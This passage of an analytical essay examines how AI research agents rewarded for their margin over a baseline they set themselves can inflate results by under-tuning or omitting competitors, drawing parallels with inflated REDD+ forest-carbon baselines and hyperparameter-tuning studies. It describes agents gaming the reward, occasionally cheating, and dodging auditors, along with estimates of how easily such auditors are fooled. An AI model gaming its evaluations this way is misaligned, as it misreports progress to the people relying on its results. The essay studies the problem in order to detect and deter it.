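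In the extremal kind, optimisation moves the experiment into conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A two-point margin between email classifiers trained on thousands of emails may be a decent guide to which is better. An agent looking for a 20-point margin could find one by training both on 50 emails, where the baseline fails almost completely. The measurement would be correct but poor evidence of how the two compare in normal use.

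The causal form of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes the measure, or one of its causes, in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers doesn't necessarily write better ones. Similarly, an agent that runs its baseline with the wrong learning rate can widen its margin without improving its method.

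The reward is unusually easy to inflate because it subtracts the baseline's score. Each point the agent takes off its own copy of the baseline adds a point to the reported margin R and nothing to the true margin V. If the reward were the raw score on a fixed test, the agent would have to improve the method or interfere with the evaluation to raise it. Interfering with the evaluation is plainly cheating, but the agent can weaken a baseline just by leaving it at its default settings, which is common practice.

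The adversarial kind involves an agent that has its own goals and takes the developer's measure into account. If it knows that an auditor checks how many configurations were tried for the baseline, it might run the required number, but only with learning rates that are too high. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this kind aside because its models could not use such strategies. By 2026, the research agents that Chen and colleagues tested did occasionally cheat.

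The causal and adversarial kinds overlap when the developer has created the agent's goal by rewarding it. Manheim and Garrabrant call one such case the normal cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to kill because the British authorities paid for dead ones. In their model, the agent finds a cause of the measure that the person in charge had overlooked or treated as constant, and changes it. A developer who assumes the baseline is fixed makes this mistake. The mechanism is causal, but Manheim and Garrabrant classify it as adversarial because the agent makes the change, not the person who chose the measure. The causal label is more useful for a weak baseline that emerges from training, since the agent need not intend anything.

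### Payment by margin in forest conservation

Forest carbon credits offer a test of this arrangement among people, because they pay for a margin over a baseline that the seller helps to set. Under a scheme called REDD+, a developer protects a threatened forest and sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the protection keeps out of the air. The calculation starts from

avoided deforestation = baseline deforestation − observed deforestation

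The baseline is a forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. Developers typically made it by using one of several approved methods to extrapolate past deforestation in a reference area they had selected. The more "catastrophic" the baseline, the more credits a project can claim (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*).

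The best-known test of these baselines is *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), a study in *Science* led by Thales West, a former project developer and auditor. His team examined 26 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected places that resembled the project area in size, deforestation pressure and other respects. They then compared deforestation in the project with deforestation in its control, rather than with the developer's forecast.

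Eighteen of the projects had published enough about their baselines for a comparison of credits. These projects expected to generate 89 million credits, but only 5.4 million, or 6.1%, corresponded to additional reductions in emissions, according to an article by co-author Sven Wunder for CIFOR, a forestry research organisation. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 68% of the credits came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

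The main reply came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, who called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. One of them sat on an advisory group at Verra, the organisation that certified the projects. They made four objections:

- The satellite data miss some deforestation and report some that didn't happen. Both errors shrink the measured difference between a project and its control, in some dry African regions by as much as 89%.
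- Many controls were poor matches. One Congolese rainforest project had four comparison sites, three of them in savanna. Of 30 controls, 24 failed at least one of two standard validation tests.
- West's team compared their estimates with the credits that projects had forecast, about 89 million, instead of the 65 million they actually issued. They also made an error in converting hectares to carbon.
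- The sample covered about a quarter of the registered projects and was not random.

The third objection is the easiest to quantify. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that correcting both errors raises the share of genuine credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they acknowledge is "still far from 100%". The rest of their case is that the method can't support any precise figure.

A later paper, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this by combining six evaluations covering 44 projects. West is a co-author, so the synthesis is not fully independent of his earlier study. Its results are more favourable to the projects, since 36 of the 44 reduced deforestation to some degree, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. But in total the projects had claimed 10.7 times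 as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers of credits, the ratio was about 4.

Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellite data. In 36 project areas, the median deforestation rate was 0.26% a year in a public global dataset and 0.17% in the developers' own maps, so the public data did not miss deforestation that the developers had found. Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different dataset, though, so the test doesn't fully settle their point.

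Other estimates are less severe. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* puts the genuine share at 24.7% on average for 48 projects. The exact figure is uncertain, but these evaluations all found that the baselines were too high overall.

For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues could separate the sources of the excess, much as the three-part split does for a research agent. They attribute about 57% to the choice of reference area and 78% to the forecasting model. These shares add up to more than 100% because the developers' maps recorded less deforestation, which lowered their claims. The shares are rough because there were so few projects. The reference areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested than the projects, so they were more exposed to logging and farming. For most projects, another approved method or different settings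 would have given a more credible baseline.

Random forecasting errors would have produced baselines that were too low about as often as too high, but Swinfield and colleagues found 32 projects that had claimed significantly more than they achieved and three that had claimed less. None of this proves that developers inflated their baselines on purpose, because forecasting deforestation is hard and many projects were in remote forests that faced little threat.

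The comparison with forest projects is imperfect because a research agent's baseline is easier to check. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a forest without its project, and people have argued for years about the right controls. But anyone with the code and enough compute can tune a research agent's baseline and run it again, so a developer willing to pay for that check could catch a weak baseline within days.

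The carbon market has since started to take baselines away from project developers. Newer rules use the average deforestation rate of a whole jurisdiction, calculated by data providers with no financial stake in the credits. Swinfield and colleagues see this as a substantial improvement but warn that even an independently calculated average will be too high if jurisdictions join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway. A research agent that could choose among several independently tuned baselines could similarly pick the one it expected to beat most easily.

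### What would have to hold the agent back

One reply is that an agent may value honesty and tune the baseline properly despite the reward. Developers do train models to be honest, and most human researchers don't exploit every chance to flatter their results. But this is enough only if the agent's honesty covers more than avoiding false statements, because an agent can truthfully say it ran the baseline with default settings and still report an inflated margin.

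The agent would also have to tune its baseline with equal care on every attempt. Training reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than others, and a carelessly tuned baseline is easier to beat. If the agent is careful nine times out of ten, training can reinforce the tenth attempt, so an agent that is usually honest at the start might not stay that way. If it took equal care every time, its baselines would differ only by luck, and training would have little carelessness to reinforce.

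A second reply is that detection may be costly to the agent. Suppose an auditor flags a weak baseline with probability p and a fair one, by mistake, with probability f, and each flag costs the agent F points of reward. Weakening the baseline by g points stops paying once

(p − f) × F > g

Luo and colleagues' auditor was 51% accurate when it saw only the paper and 74% accurate when it also saw the logs and code. If flawed and sound papers are equally common, then p − f, the difference between its chances of flagging a flawed paper and a sound one, is 0.02 without the logs and code and 0.48 with them. To deter an agent from under-tuning the baseline to gain 2.5 points of task accuracy, the penalty would have to exceed 125 points without the logs and code, or 5.2 points with them. An auditor that sees only the paper can't realistically deter that gain, because the penalty would have to be larger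 than the entire 100-point accuracy scale.

The second penalty is feasible, but if the auditor is as likely to flag a fair attempt as to miss an unfair one, about a quarter of fair attempts would also be penalised. The auditor may be more or less accurate on under-tuned baselines specifically. Training against any auditor would also favour weak baselines that the auditor misses. Rerunning a random sample of baselines with proper tuning would be more reliable, because the agent can't argue away a higher score from the rerun.

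The remaining reply is to require a minimum effort on the baseline. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such constraints as a substitute for incentives when an employer can't measure performance well. In the example with 20 configurations, a rule requiring an equal split brings the expected margin back to zero. The agent would do only the required minimum, which is acceptable if that minimum is high enough.

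A count of configurations measures effort rather than quality. The agent could spend its ten required tries on settings that were unlikely to work, so someone else would have to fix the search range as well as the number of tries. Carbon certification shows how a looser rule can fail. Two of the approved methods required reference areas whose exposure to the causes of deforestation was within 10% of the range found in the project, and a third allowed 20%. Still, 82% of the 17 projects with mapped reference areas used areas containing places easier to reach than anywhere in the project.

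A stricter version makes a second agent responsible for the baseline and rewards that agent for the baseline's score. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend making each task one worker's responsibility, so that pay for one task doesn't draw effort away from another. The second agent would need its own compute and could have no share in the first agent's reward. Someone would still have to decide which competing method the second agent should tune.

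## How much margin an under-tuned baseline adds

Any margin between two copies of the same method must come from something other than the method. Suppose an email classifier's accuracy across randomly chosen configurations is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If an agent labels one copy "new", tries 100 configurations for it and keeps the best result, but runs the other copy only once, it will report a margin of about 3.8 points on average. With ten configurations for the "new" copy, the average margin is still about 2.3 points.

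| Configurations tried | Expected best score, in points above the average configuration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

The expected margin for any pair of budgets is the difference between their rows. Trying 100 configurations of the new method and 50 of the baseline adds only 0.4 points, while trying ten and one adds 2.3. The margin therefore depends most on whether the baseline was tuned at all.

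The gain is often smaller than the table suggests, because a neglected baseline usually runs at its published default settings, which someone chose with some care. If the default beats 90% of random configurations, it scores 1.9 points above the average configuration. The best of 100 then beats the default by 1.8 points, compared with 3.8 points over the average.

Random seeds also inflate the leads in the table, because they account for part of the spread between configurations. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and seed noise has one of 0.9, the total standard deviation is still 1.5, but only 64% of the winner's lead is real. The lead of 3.8 points would shrink to about 2.4 on fresh test data, but an agent that reported validation scores would still report all 3.8.

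### Estimating the curve from real trials

Researchers don't have to assume a normal distribution, because an ordinary random search already produces the data they need. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to use it. Sort the validation scores of B random trials from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The expected best of n trials is then approximately the sum, over all i, of

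vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that all n scores drawn from the list rank i or lower, so the bracket is the chance that the best of them is vᵢ. For five trials that scored 76, 78, 79, 80 and 82, the formula gives 79.0 for a single trial and 80.1 for the best of two.

These estimates are slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. Their corrected formula draws each trial at most once and gives 80.4 for the best of two. The gap widens as n approaches B. For the best of five, the original formula gives 81.3 and the corrected one gives 82.

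This bias can change which method appears to win. Tang and colleagues simulated searches based on real results from two document classifiers. With 25 trials per search, the original formula on average put the weaker classifier ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also found that, at a budget of 20 trials, a common method's 95% confidence intervals for these estimates contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Anyone checking how far a baseline could have risen should use the corrected formula and run more trials than the budget in question.

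### Conclusions that change with the budget

Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many tuning trials each gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network at grading the sentiment of sentences on a five-step scale. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. But with fewer than about ten trials each, logistic regression had the higher expected score.

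Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a published conclusion about ELMo, an early language model that other programs could build on. An earlier team had found that leaving ELMo unchanged worked better than training it further for each task. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion with six hours to a day of search. With ten days, further training worked better. With less than two hours, an older technique that needs less compute beat both.

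Another of their examples looks like under-tuning. A paper introduced a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another and reported that it beat three competitors. Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials each model needed to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed two, and the proposed model needed 20. With a larger budget, all four models clearly beat their published scores, and the best model depended on the budget. The counts are rough because the paper did not describe its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the ranges themselves.

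A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the winning method had the smaller budget, because it would also win with a larger one. A method that wins with the larger budget may owe its win to the tuning. Dodge and colleagues illustrate this with work by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who gave an older type of language model, the LSTM, 1,500 rounds of automated tuning. If a new model beats that LSTM with less tuning, the result is informative, but if it loses, the cause could be either the model or the tuning.

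The choice of what to tune can also change a conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, trained an image classifier with two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. SGD is a basic method, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. When they tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD reached higher test accuracy, as a well-known paper had reported. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's formula, the two were practically equal. The first result looked statistically significant, so a significance test would not have exposed the problem.

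Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of how large its recent gradients were, plus ε. Cooper and colleagues kept raising ε until Adam got worse, and settled on values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². A search wide enough to include those values lets Adam behave much like the optimizer it is compared with, SGD with momentum, because ε is then much larger than the gradient term.

Cooper and colleagues call the general problem hyperparameter deception. Let p be a conclusion such as "SGD beats Adam". A way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if, within compute time t, somebody could produce search results that lead a reader to conclude p, and could also produce results that lead the reader to conclude the opposite. A trustworthy procedure rules this out:

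¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p)

Here ◇ₜ means "an imaginary demon could bring it about within time t", B means "the reader concludes", and ¬ means "not". The demon picks the search ranges and seeds, runs as many searches as time allows, and deletes the results it dislikes. Cooper and colleagues use the demon as a worst case for honest researchers who choose ranges by habit. It is a more realistic model of an agent trained to increase its margin over the baseline than of those researchers.

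### What retuning did to published margins

Some of the best measurements come from research on optimisers for language models. The standard optimiser is AdamW, and many papers claim that a new one trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. In six experiments with models of up to about 500 million parameters, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated this until nothing improved. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller models. They measured speed by how much text each optimiser needed to reach a given prediction error.

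At least four papers that claimed to double the speed of AdamW had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Wen and colleagues made that baseline up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters by changing only its learning rate, which matches the entire speedup those papers claimed. No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

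Only part of this drop is due to under-tuning. Tuning AdamW reduces the claimed speedup from 2x to at most 1.4x. The further fall to 1.1x comes from testing larger models, which belongs to the selection part of the excess. Because speedups multiply, under-tuning accounts for a factor of at least 1.4 in a claimed doubling, so the weak baseline contributed at least as much as the best new optimiser did.

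Researchers often give both optimisers the same settings, which can leave the baseline under-tuned even though the comparison looks fair. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, one of the alternatives, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value favours one of the two. They also cite a 2021 comparison of earlier optimisers by Schmidt and colleagues, in which unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups.

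In reinforcement learning for language models, the baseline is often the same model before the extra training. The researcher doesn't have to train it further, but its measured score can still be too low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Chandak and colleagues of seven papers that claimed such training improved reasoning. Chandak and colleagues could not confirm the gains, because the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than others had already published. Stoltz and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the prompt wording, a limit on text length, and software that failed to recognise correct answers. If the software was the cause, part of the apparent gain could be the trained model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

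A baseline can also improve without a systematic search. For *Automating ML for Science*, the researchers rebuilt 20 published baselines before any agent tried to beat them. Fourteen came out about as published. Two scored lower, mainly because the researchers set aside some training data for validation, and one scored higher because part of the test data was unavailable. The remaining three scored higher because of better choices in the training set-up:

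| Benchmark | Published baseline | Rebuilt baseline | Claude Opus 4.6 | Margin over published | Margin over rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.577 | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| GEO-Bench-2 (crop maps) | 43.1 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 16.7% | 9.6% |
| MassSpecGym (identifying molecules) | 14.6 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 18.6% | 7.6% |

Measuring against the published baselines would have roughly doubled the agent's margin on these three benchmarks. The changes to the baselines were simple. For MassSpecGym, the researchers kept the saved version of the model that scored best on the benchmark's metric instead of the one that scored best on the training objective. For DART-Eval, they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, which took about the same time.

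### Agents against a better baseline

For AI agents, the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs without changing their results. The reward for a correct program is

r = max(0, 1 − T/B)

where T is its running time and B the original program's. A program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5. The agent cannot change B, but the original program may still have poor settings. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a short recipe of standard build settings, such as the compiler's highest optimisation level and the processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once. They fixed the recipe before any run and applied it without touching the source code.

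The recipe alone gave a 2.23x speedup on GROMACS, a molecular simulation program. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached speedups of 2.18x to 2.21x in three runs. Each run earned a reward of about 0.54, but would have earned nothing against a properly configured GROMACS baseline.

On the other 31 programs, the recipe never made the program even 1.25 times as fast, and on 23 tasks Liu and colleagues kept the original settings. The agents' average rewards ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%, and using the better baseline lowered them by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Some large gains did not come from settings. On one task, which required solving a large system of equations, GPT-6 Astra made the program 29 to 37 times as fast, while the recipe made no difference.

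So on average, poor settings barely affected the scores. The average would be less reassuring if agents could choose their own baselines, because a margin reward would push them towards cases like GROMACS. The tuning recipe also has only three steps, so a wider search might have found more improvement.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger baselines at Amazon, where agents improved two systems for recommending books. Engineers had spent four working weeks on the baseline for the first system. It predicted a customer's next purchase within six suggestions 3.79% of the time, and the agents raised this by a factor of 1.82, to about 6.9%. The second system sorts books into a hierarchy of similar titles. Engineers had spent two to three days on its baseline, and the agent improved the main metric by a factor of 2.1.

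The first baseline had four weeks of expert work, far more than most baselines get, so that result is hard to dismiss as under-tuning. But the agents ran more than 60 experiments on that system and more than 150 on the book hierarchy. The agent working on the hierarchy changed both settings and model architecture, so its margin includes whatever the old design would have gained from 150 more trials. Chandran and colleagues also found that this agent could raise the hierarchy's score by creating more and smaller groups of books, until the hierarchy became unusable.

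The strongest evidence that agents do more than tune comes from *Automating ML for Science*. On six benchmarks, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 with its usual 12 hours and eight GPUs, but let it change only existing settings, using standard search software. They compared this with the average of four unrestricted runs:

| Benchmark | Improvement from tuning alone | Improvement by unrestricted agent | Did the source paper tune the baseline? |
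|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.2% | 0.5% | Yes |
| DART-Eval | 2.7% | 6.1% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark matter signals) | 3.5% | 7.5% | No |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 1.4% | 11.6% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 4.3% | 45.9% | Yes |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 4.6% | 47.9% | Yes |

Tuning alone improved the baselines by 2.8% on average, while the unrestricted agent improved them by 19.9%. This is good evidence that agents' gains don't come mostly from tuning. On Mars-Bench, for example, the agent replaced the original object detector with another existing one. The original comparison may therefore have left out a stronger competitor, which is a separate issue from tuning.

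The last column qualifies the result. Tuning recovered almost half of the agent's gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the two benchmarks whose source papers had used fixed settings, but only 9% to 12% on the three already tuned baselines where the agent made a large gain. Six benchmarks are too few to prove a pattern, but these results fit the idea that tuning matters mainly when the baseline hasn't already been tuned.

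The published baseline in DART-Eval scored 0.515. Rebuilding it raised the score to 0.544, and tuning would add another 2.7%, bringing it to about 0.559. The agent scored 0.577. Rebuilding and tuning the existing method would therefore have closed about 70% of the gap between the published baseline and the agent.

The same researchers also wrote optional instructions to help agents use their computing time well. These forbid the agent from spending its first round of experiments on tuning the baseline, running it with several seeds or reimplementing it. The advice is sensible there because people had already measured the baseline. An agent that set its own baseline and followed the same advice would under-tune it because its developers had told it to.

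### Poor settings and broken ones

In most of these cases, under-tuning is a causal Goodhart effect, and the tuning curve limits how much margin it adds. The added margin was at most a few points in the example at the start of this section and about a factor of two in the optimiser papers.

The added margin is largest when the baseline is badly configured, and it then has no fixed limit. Liu and colleagues ran one agent's version of GROMACS under four combinations of build and runtime settings, without changing the source code. All four gave correct results, but the fastest ran about seven times as fast as the slowest. The best setting for one option also depended on another. With the processor's vector instructions turned on, the program ran 2.12 times as fast as the original on four threads and 0.71 times as fast on one.

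An agent working on Palabos, a program that simulates fluids, ran into a worse case. With the default number of threads, its program took 11 minutes because it tried to use all of the machine's 192 processors, although the task allowed only a few. With four threads, it took 1.5 seconds. An agent that fixed the thread count for its own version and left the baseline at the default could report a 440-fold speedup without improving anything.

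Broken baselines produce the largest false margins, but they are also the easiest to catch. A baseline that scores far below the existing method's published result on the same test is suspect, and Chandak and colleagues found the problem in reinforcement learning by making that comparison. It doesn't catch ordinary under-tuning as well, because the published score may also come from an under-tuned method. The AdamW recipe, for example, was popular partly because so many papers had used it.

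### Whether equal budgets are enough

Eimer and colleagues want the baseline to get the same budget and as much hand-tuning as the new method. A rule that covers only the number of trials still lets the agent search a poor range for the baseline.

In the earlier example of two copies of one classifier, suppose the agent searches a wide range of configurations for the "new" copy, where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For the baseline, it searches a narrow range around a mediocre configuration, where the average score is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.3. The expected margin is 1.8 points with ten trials each and 3.0 with 100 trials each. Requiring more trials increases the false margin because extra trials raise the best score more in the wide range than in the narrow one.

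The agent can also choose when to stop tuning. In the sentiment experiment by Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression leads if both searches end after five trials, and the neural network leads if both end after 50. An agent could pick whichever number of trials favors its method and still give the baseline the same number.

Equal tuning is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal running time or an equal number of trials. Each trial took 39 seconds on a graphics card for the neural network and 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression, so equal running time would give logistic regression roughly 25 trials for every trial of the network. Dodge and colleagues also point out that years of experience have narrowed the sensible ranges for popular methods. An equal number of trials may therefore favour a familiar baseline over a new method whose good settings nobody knows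 yet.

Honest and careful teams can also disagree about the range. While Wen and colleagues were comparing optimisers, Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison and ranked the top optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens (pieces of text), while the other team's most thorough experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000, probably because the teams had different hardware.

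Cooper and colleagues offer a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The researcher runs one long random search, splits it into R groups of K trials, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The demon cannot force contradictory conclusions within time t if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

No configuration may be more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted search as under another, so γ limits how much the permitted search ranges can differ. The required number of groups grows only with the square root of t, so an honest researcher can defend against a demon that has far more compute.

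However, the guarantee depends heavily on γ. Suppose each trial takes one unit of time, the researcher runs trials in groups of ten, and the demon has time for 10,000 trials. If γ is 0.1, the researcher needs about 53 groups, or 530 trials. If γ is 1, the researcher needs almost 47,000 trials, which is more than the demon can run. The defence is practical only if someone other than the agent has already set a fairly narrow search range.

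When Cooper and colleagues tried a looser version on SGD and Adam, with 200 trials per optimiser, SGD failed to beat Adam in 79% of their resampled comparisons. That was enough for a conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but not if they required 80%. For two methods this close, it may be best to call the experiment inconclusive.

It takes less work to check where the baseline's best configuration lies in the search range. If it is at the edge, the search probably stopped too soon, and the agent should extend the range until scores fall, as Cooper and colleagues did with ε. This check would still miss settings the agent never varied, so someone other than the agent should also decide which settings to vary.

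### How to measure the effect directly

The retuning studies cover papers written by people, and in the three projects with agents, people supplied the baseline. To measure the added margin directly, an independent team would draw a random sample of comparisons from agents that set their own baselines, tune each baseline over a range the agent did not help choose, and record how much its score rose. If the rise varied between comparisons with a standard deviation of 2 points, a sample of 100 would estimate the average rise to within about 0.4 points. The team should also report the largest rises, because a margin reward would reinforce those cases most.

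This would measure how much of the margin comes from under-tuning, but not whether the reward causes it. To test that, developers could train two copies of one agent on the same tasks, rewarding one for its margin over its own baseline and the other for its margin over a baseline set by someone else. Both agents would still report comparisons with their own baselines. The independent team would retune those baselines at several points during training, without letting the results affect the reward. If the gain from retuning grew only for the first agent, the reward would be the likely cause. If it stayed at 2 points for both, the problem would be ordinary carelessness, and a rule about tuning might be enough to fix it.

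Tuning records should be easier to get for agents than for human researchers. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference, only 10% gave the number of tuning trials and 8% gave the search ranges, whereas developers can log every run an agent makes. Computing time is the harder problem. In Amazon's more compute-intensive system, a single experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, so giving the baseline 60 trials of its own would take at least 540 hours. The first measurements will probably come from small experiments, which may understate the effect because an agent saves the most computing time by skipping the baseline's tuning when every run is large.

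## How much margin comes from leaving out the strongest competitor

An agent can tune its baseline thoroughly and report every score correctly, yet still overstate its progress by leaving out a stronger existing method. Repeating its experiments won't reveal the omission, because the numbers will be the same. A checker can expose an under-tuned baseline by rerunning it with better settings, but to expose an omission, the checker has to know that the missing competitor exists, find working code for it and tune it. Stoltz and colleagues also separate the two problems in their discussion of language model benchmarks, where they note that developers usually pick the competing models themselves and then rescore them.

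In the email classifier example, where the agent ran only one competitor, leaving out the strongest one added 1.5 points to the margin. If an agent runs several competitors and reports its margin over the best of them, each extra competitor uses compute and either lowers the margin or leaves it unchanged. Rewarding the margin therefore encourages the agent to run few competitors, however good or bad the new method is.

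### How the margin changes as competitors drop out

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, provide a real example. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, retested a neural network called NeuMF on a million film ratings. The test hides one film that each user has rated and counts how often a program puts it among its top five suggestions. NeuMF did so for 54.9% of users. Its margin depends on which competitors are in the comparison:

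| Strongest competitor still included | Competitor's score | NeuMF's margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM, a linear model | 55.9% | −1.0 |
| RP³β, a random walk between users and films | 49.2% | +5.6 |
| UserKNN, which looks for similar users | 49.2% | +5.7 |
| ItemKNN, which looks for similar films | 48.3% | +6.6 |
| P³α, a simpler random walk | 48.1% | +6.8 |
| TopPopular, which suggests the same popular films to everyone | 30.4% | +24.4 |

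Each row drops the strongest competitor from the row above. Removing SLIM alone turns a small loss into a clear win. The next four competitors score almost the same, so removing them one by one hardly changes the margin until only the popularity list is left.

The number of competitors an agent runs is a poor guide to how fair its comparison is. Suppose ten competitors exist for the email task, and their tuned accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. Compared with running all ten, running five chosen at random adds 0.8 points to the agent's margin on average, while running nine and leaving out only the strongest adds 1.1 points.

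The strongest competitor is sometimes one that few people would think to include. A 2018 paper introduced a neural recommender called CMN and tested it on Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, without trying a popularity list. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added one, and it scored 54.3% against CMN's 42.0%. CMN leads the best of the other simple methods by 3.7 points but trails the popularity list by 12.3. On another of the paper's datasets, the popularity list scored 18% and CMN 81%, so a researcher who started there would have had a good reason to leave it out.

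### How often papers leave out a strong method

NeuMF and CMN were among the 18 neural recommenders that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined, all presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven from the original code and data. They tuned each simple method with 35 configurations, and simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh clearly beat the simplest methods but did not consistently beat SLIM. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. These counts combine the effects of omitting simple methods and under-tuning them, because many of the original papers included some simple methods but did not report how they were tuned.

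An omission can also spread to later papers. Several used NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline, so their authors could report progress without comparing their methods with SLIM. An agent that learns which baselines are customary from the literature would repeat the omission.

A decade earlier, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) had reported similar problems in research on search engines. It collected scores from 108 papers, published between 1998 and 2008, that used document collections from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard search tasks showed no upward trend over the decade. On one popular collection, Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published afterwards. Few papers used a standard system like Terrier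 as a baseline.

*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) argues that some readers went too far in concluding from this research that search had stopped improving. The record scores often came from systems given a long description of what the user wanted, while many papers used only a short query. When compared only with other short-query scores, most of the published results on two collections beat the previous record. Weak baselines were common, but they didn't account for all of the reported progress.

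*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) gives the most detailed count. It reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics, which standard numerical solvers have handled for decades. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 used a weak baseline, two may have used one, and 14 made a fair comparison.

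A paper's baseline counted as weak if the paper broke either of two rules:

- Compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal speed. A standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate, so timing it at its most precise setting is a form of under-tuning.
- Use a solver that is efficient for the equation in question. Breaking this rule is closer to omission.

Twenty-five papers broke the rule about efficient solvers, and the other 35 broke only the rule about equal accuracy. Six of the 25 aren't cases of omission. Three had run a stronger baseline but quoted the weaker one in the abstract, and three used a slow implementation or an unsuitable version of a solver. The other 19 papers, a quarter of the total, compared their method with one much less efficient than others available in the field.

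McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger solver as the baseline. In nine of them, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one, and in seven it beat the machine learning method. One paper had reported a 12-fold speedup on Poisson's equation, but the same method was 35 to 500 times slower than LU decomposition, a textbook technique. The ten comparisons were mostly simple problems from highly cited papers, so these proportions may not hold across the field. The count of 60 could be too low, though, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

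### Why readers can't correct for an omission

If a new technique improves a weak search engine by 5%, a reader might hope it would improve a strong one by about as much. Leaving the strongest engine out of the comparison would then be a minor fault, since someone could add the technique to it later.

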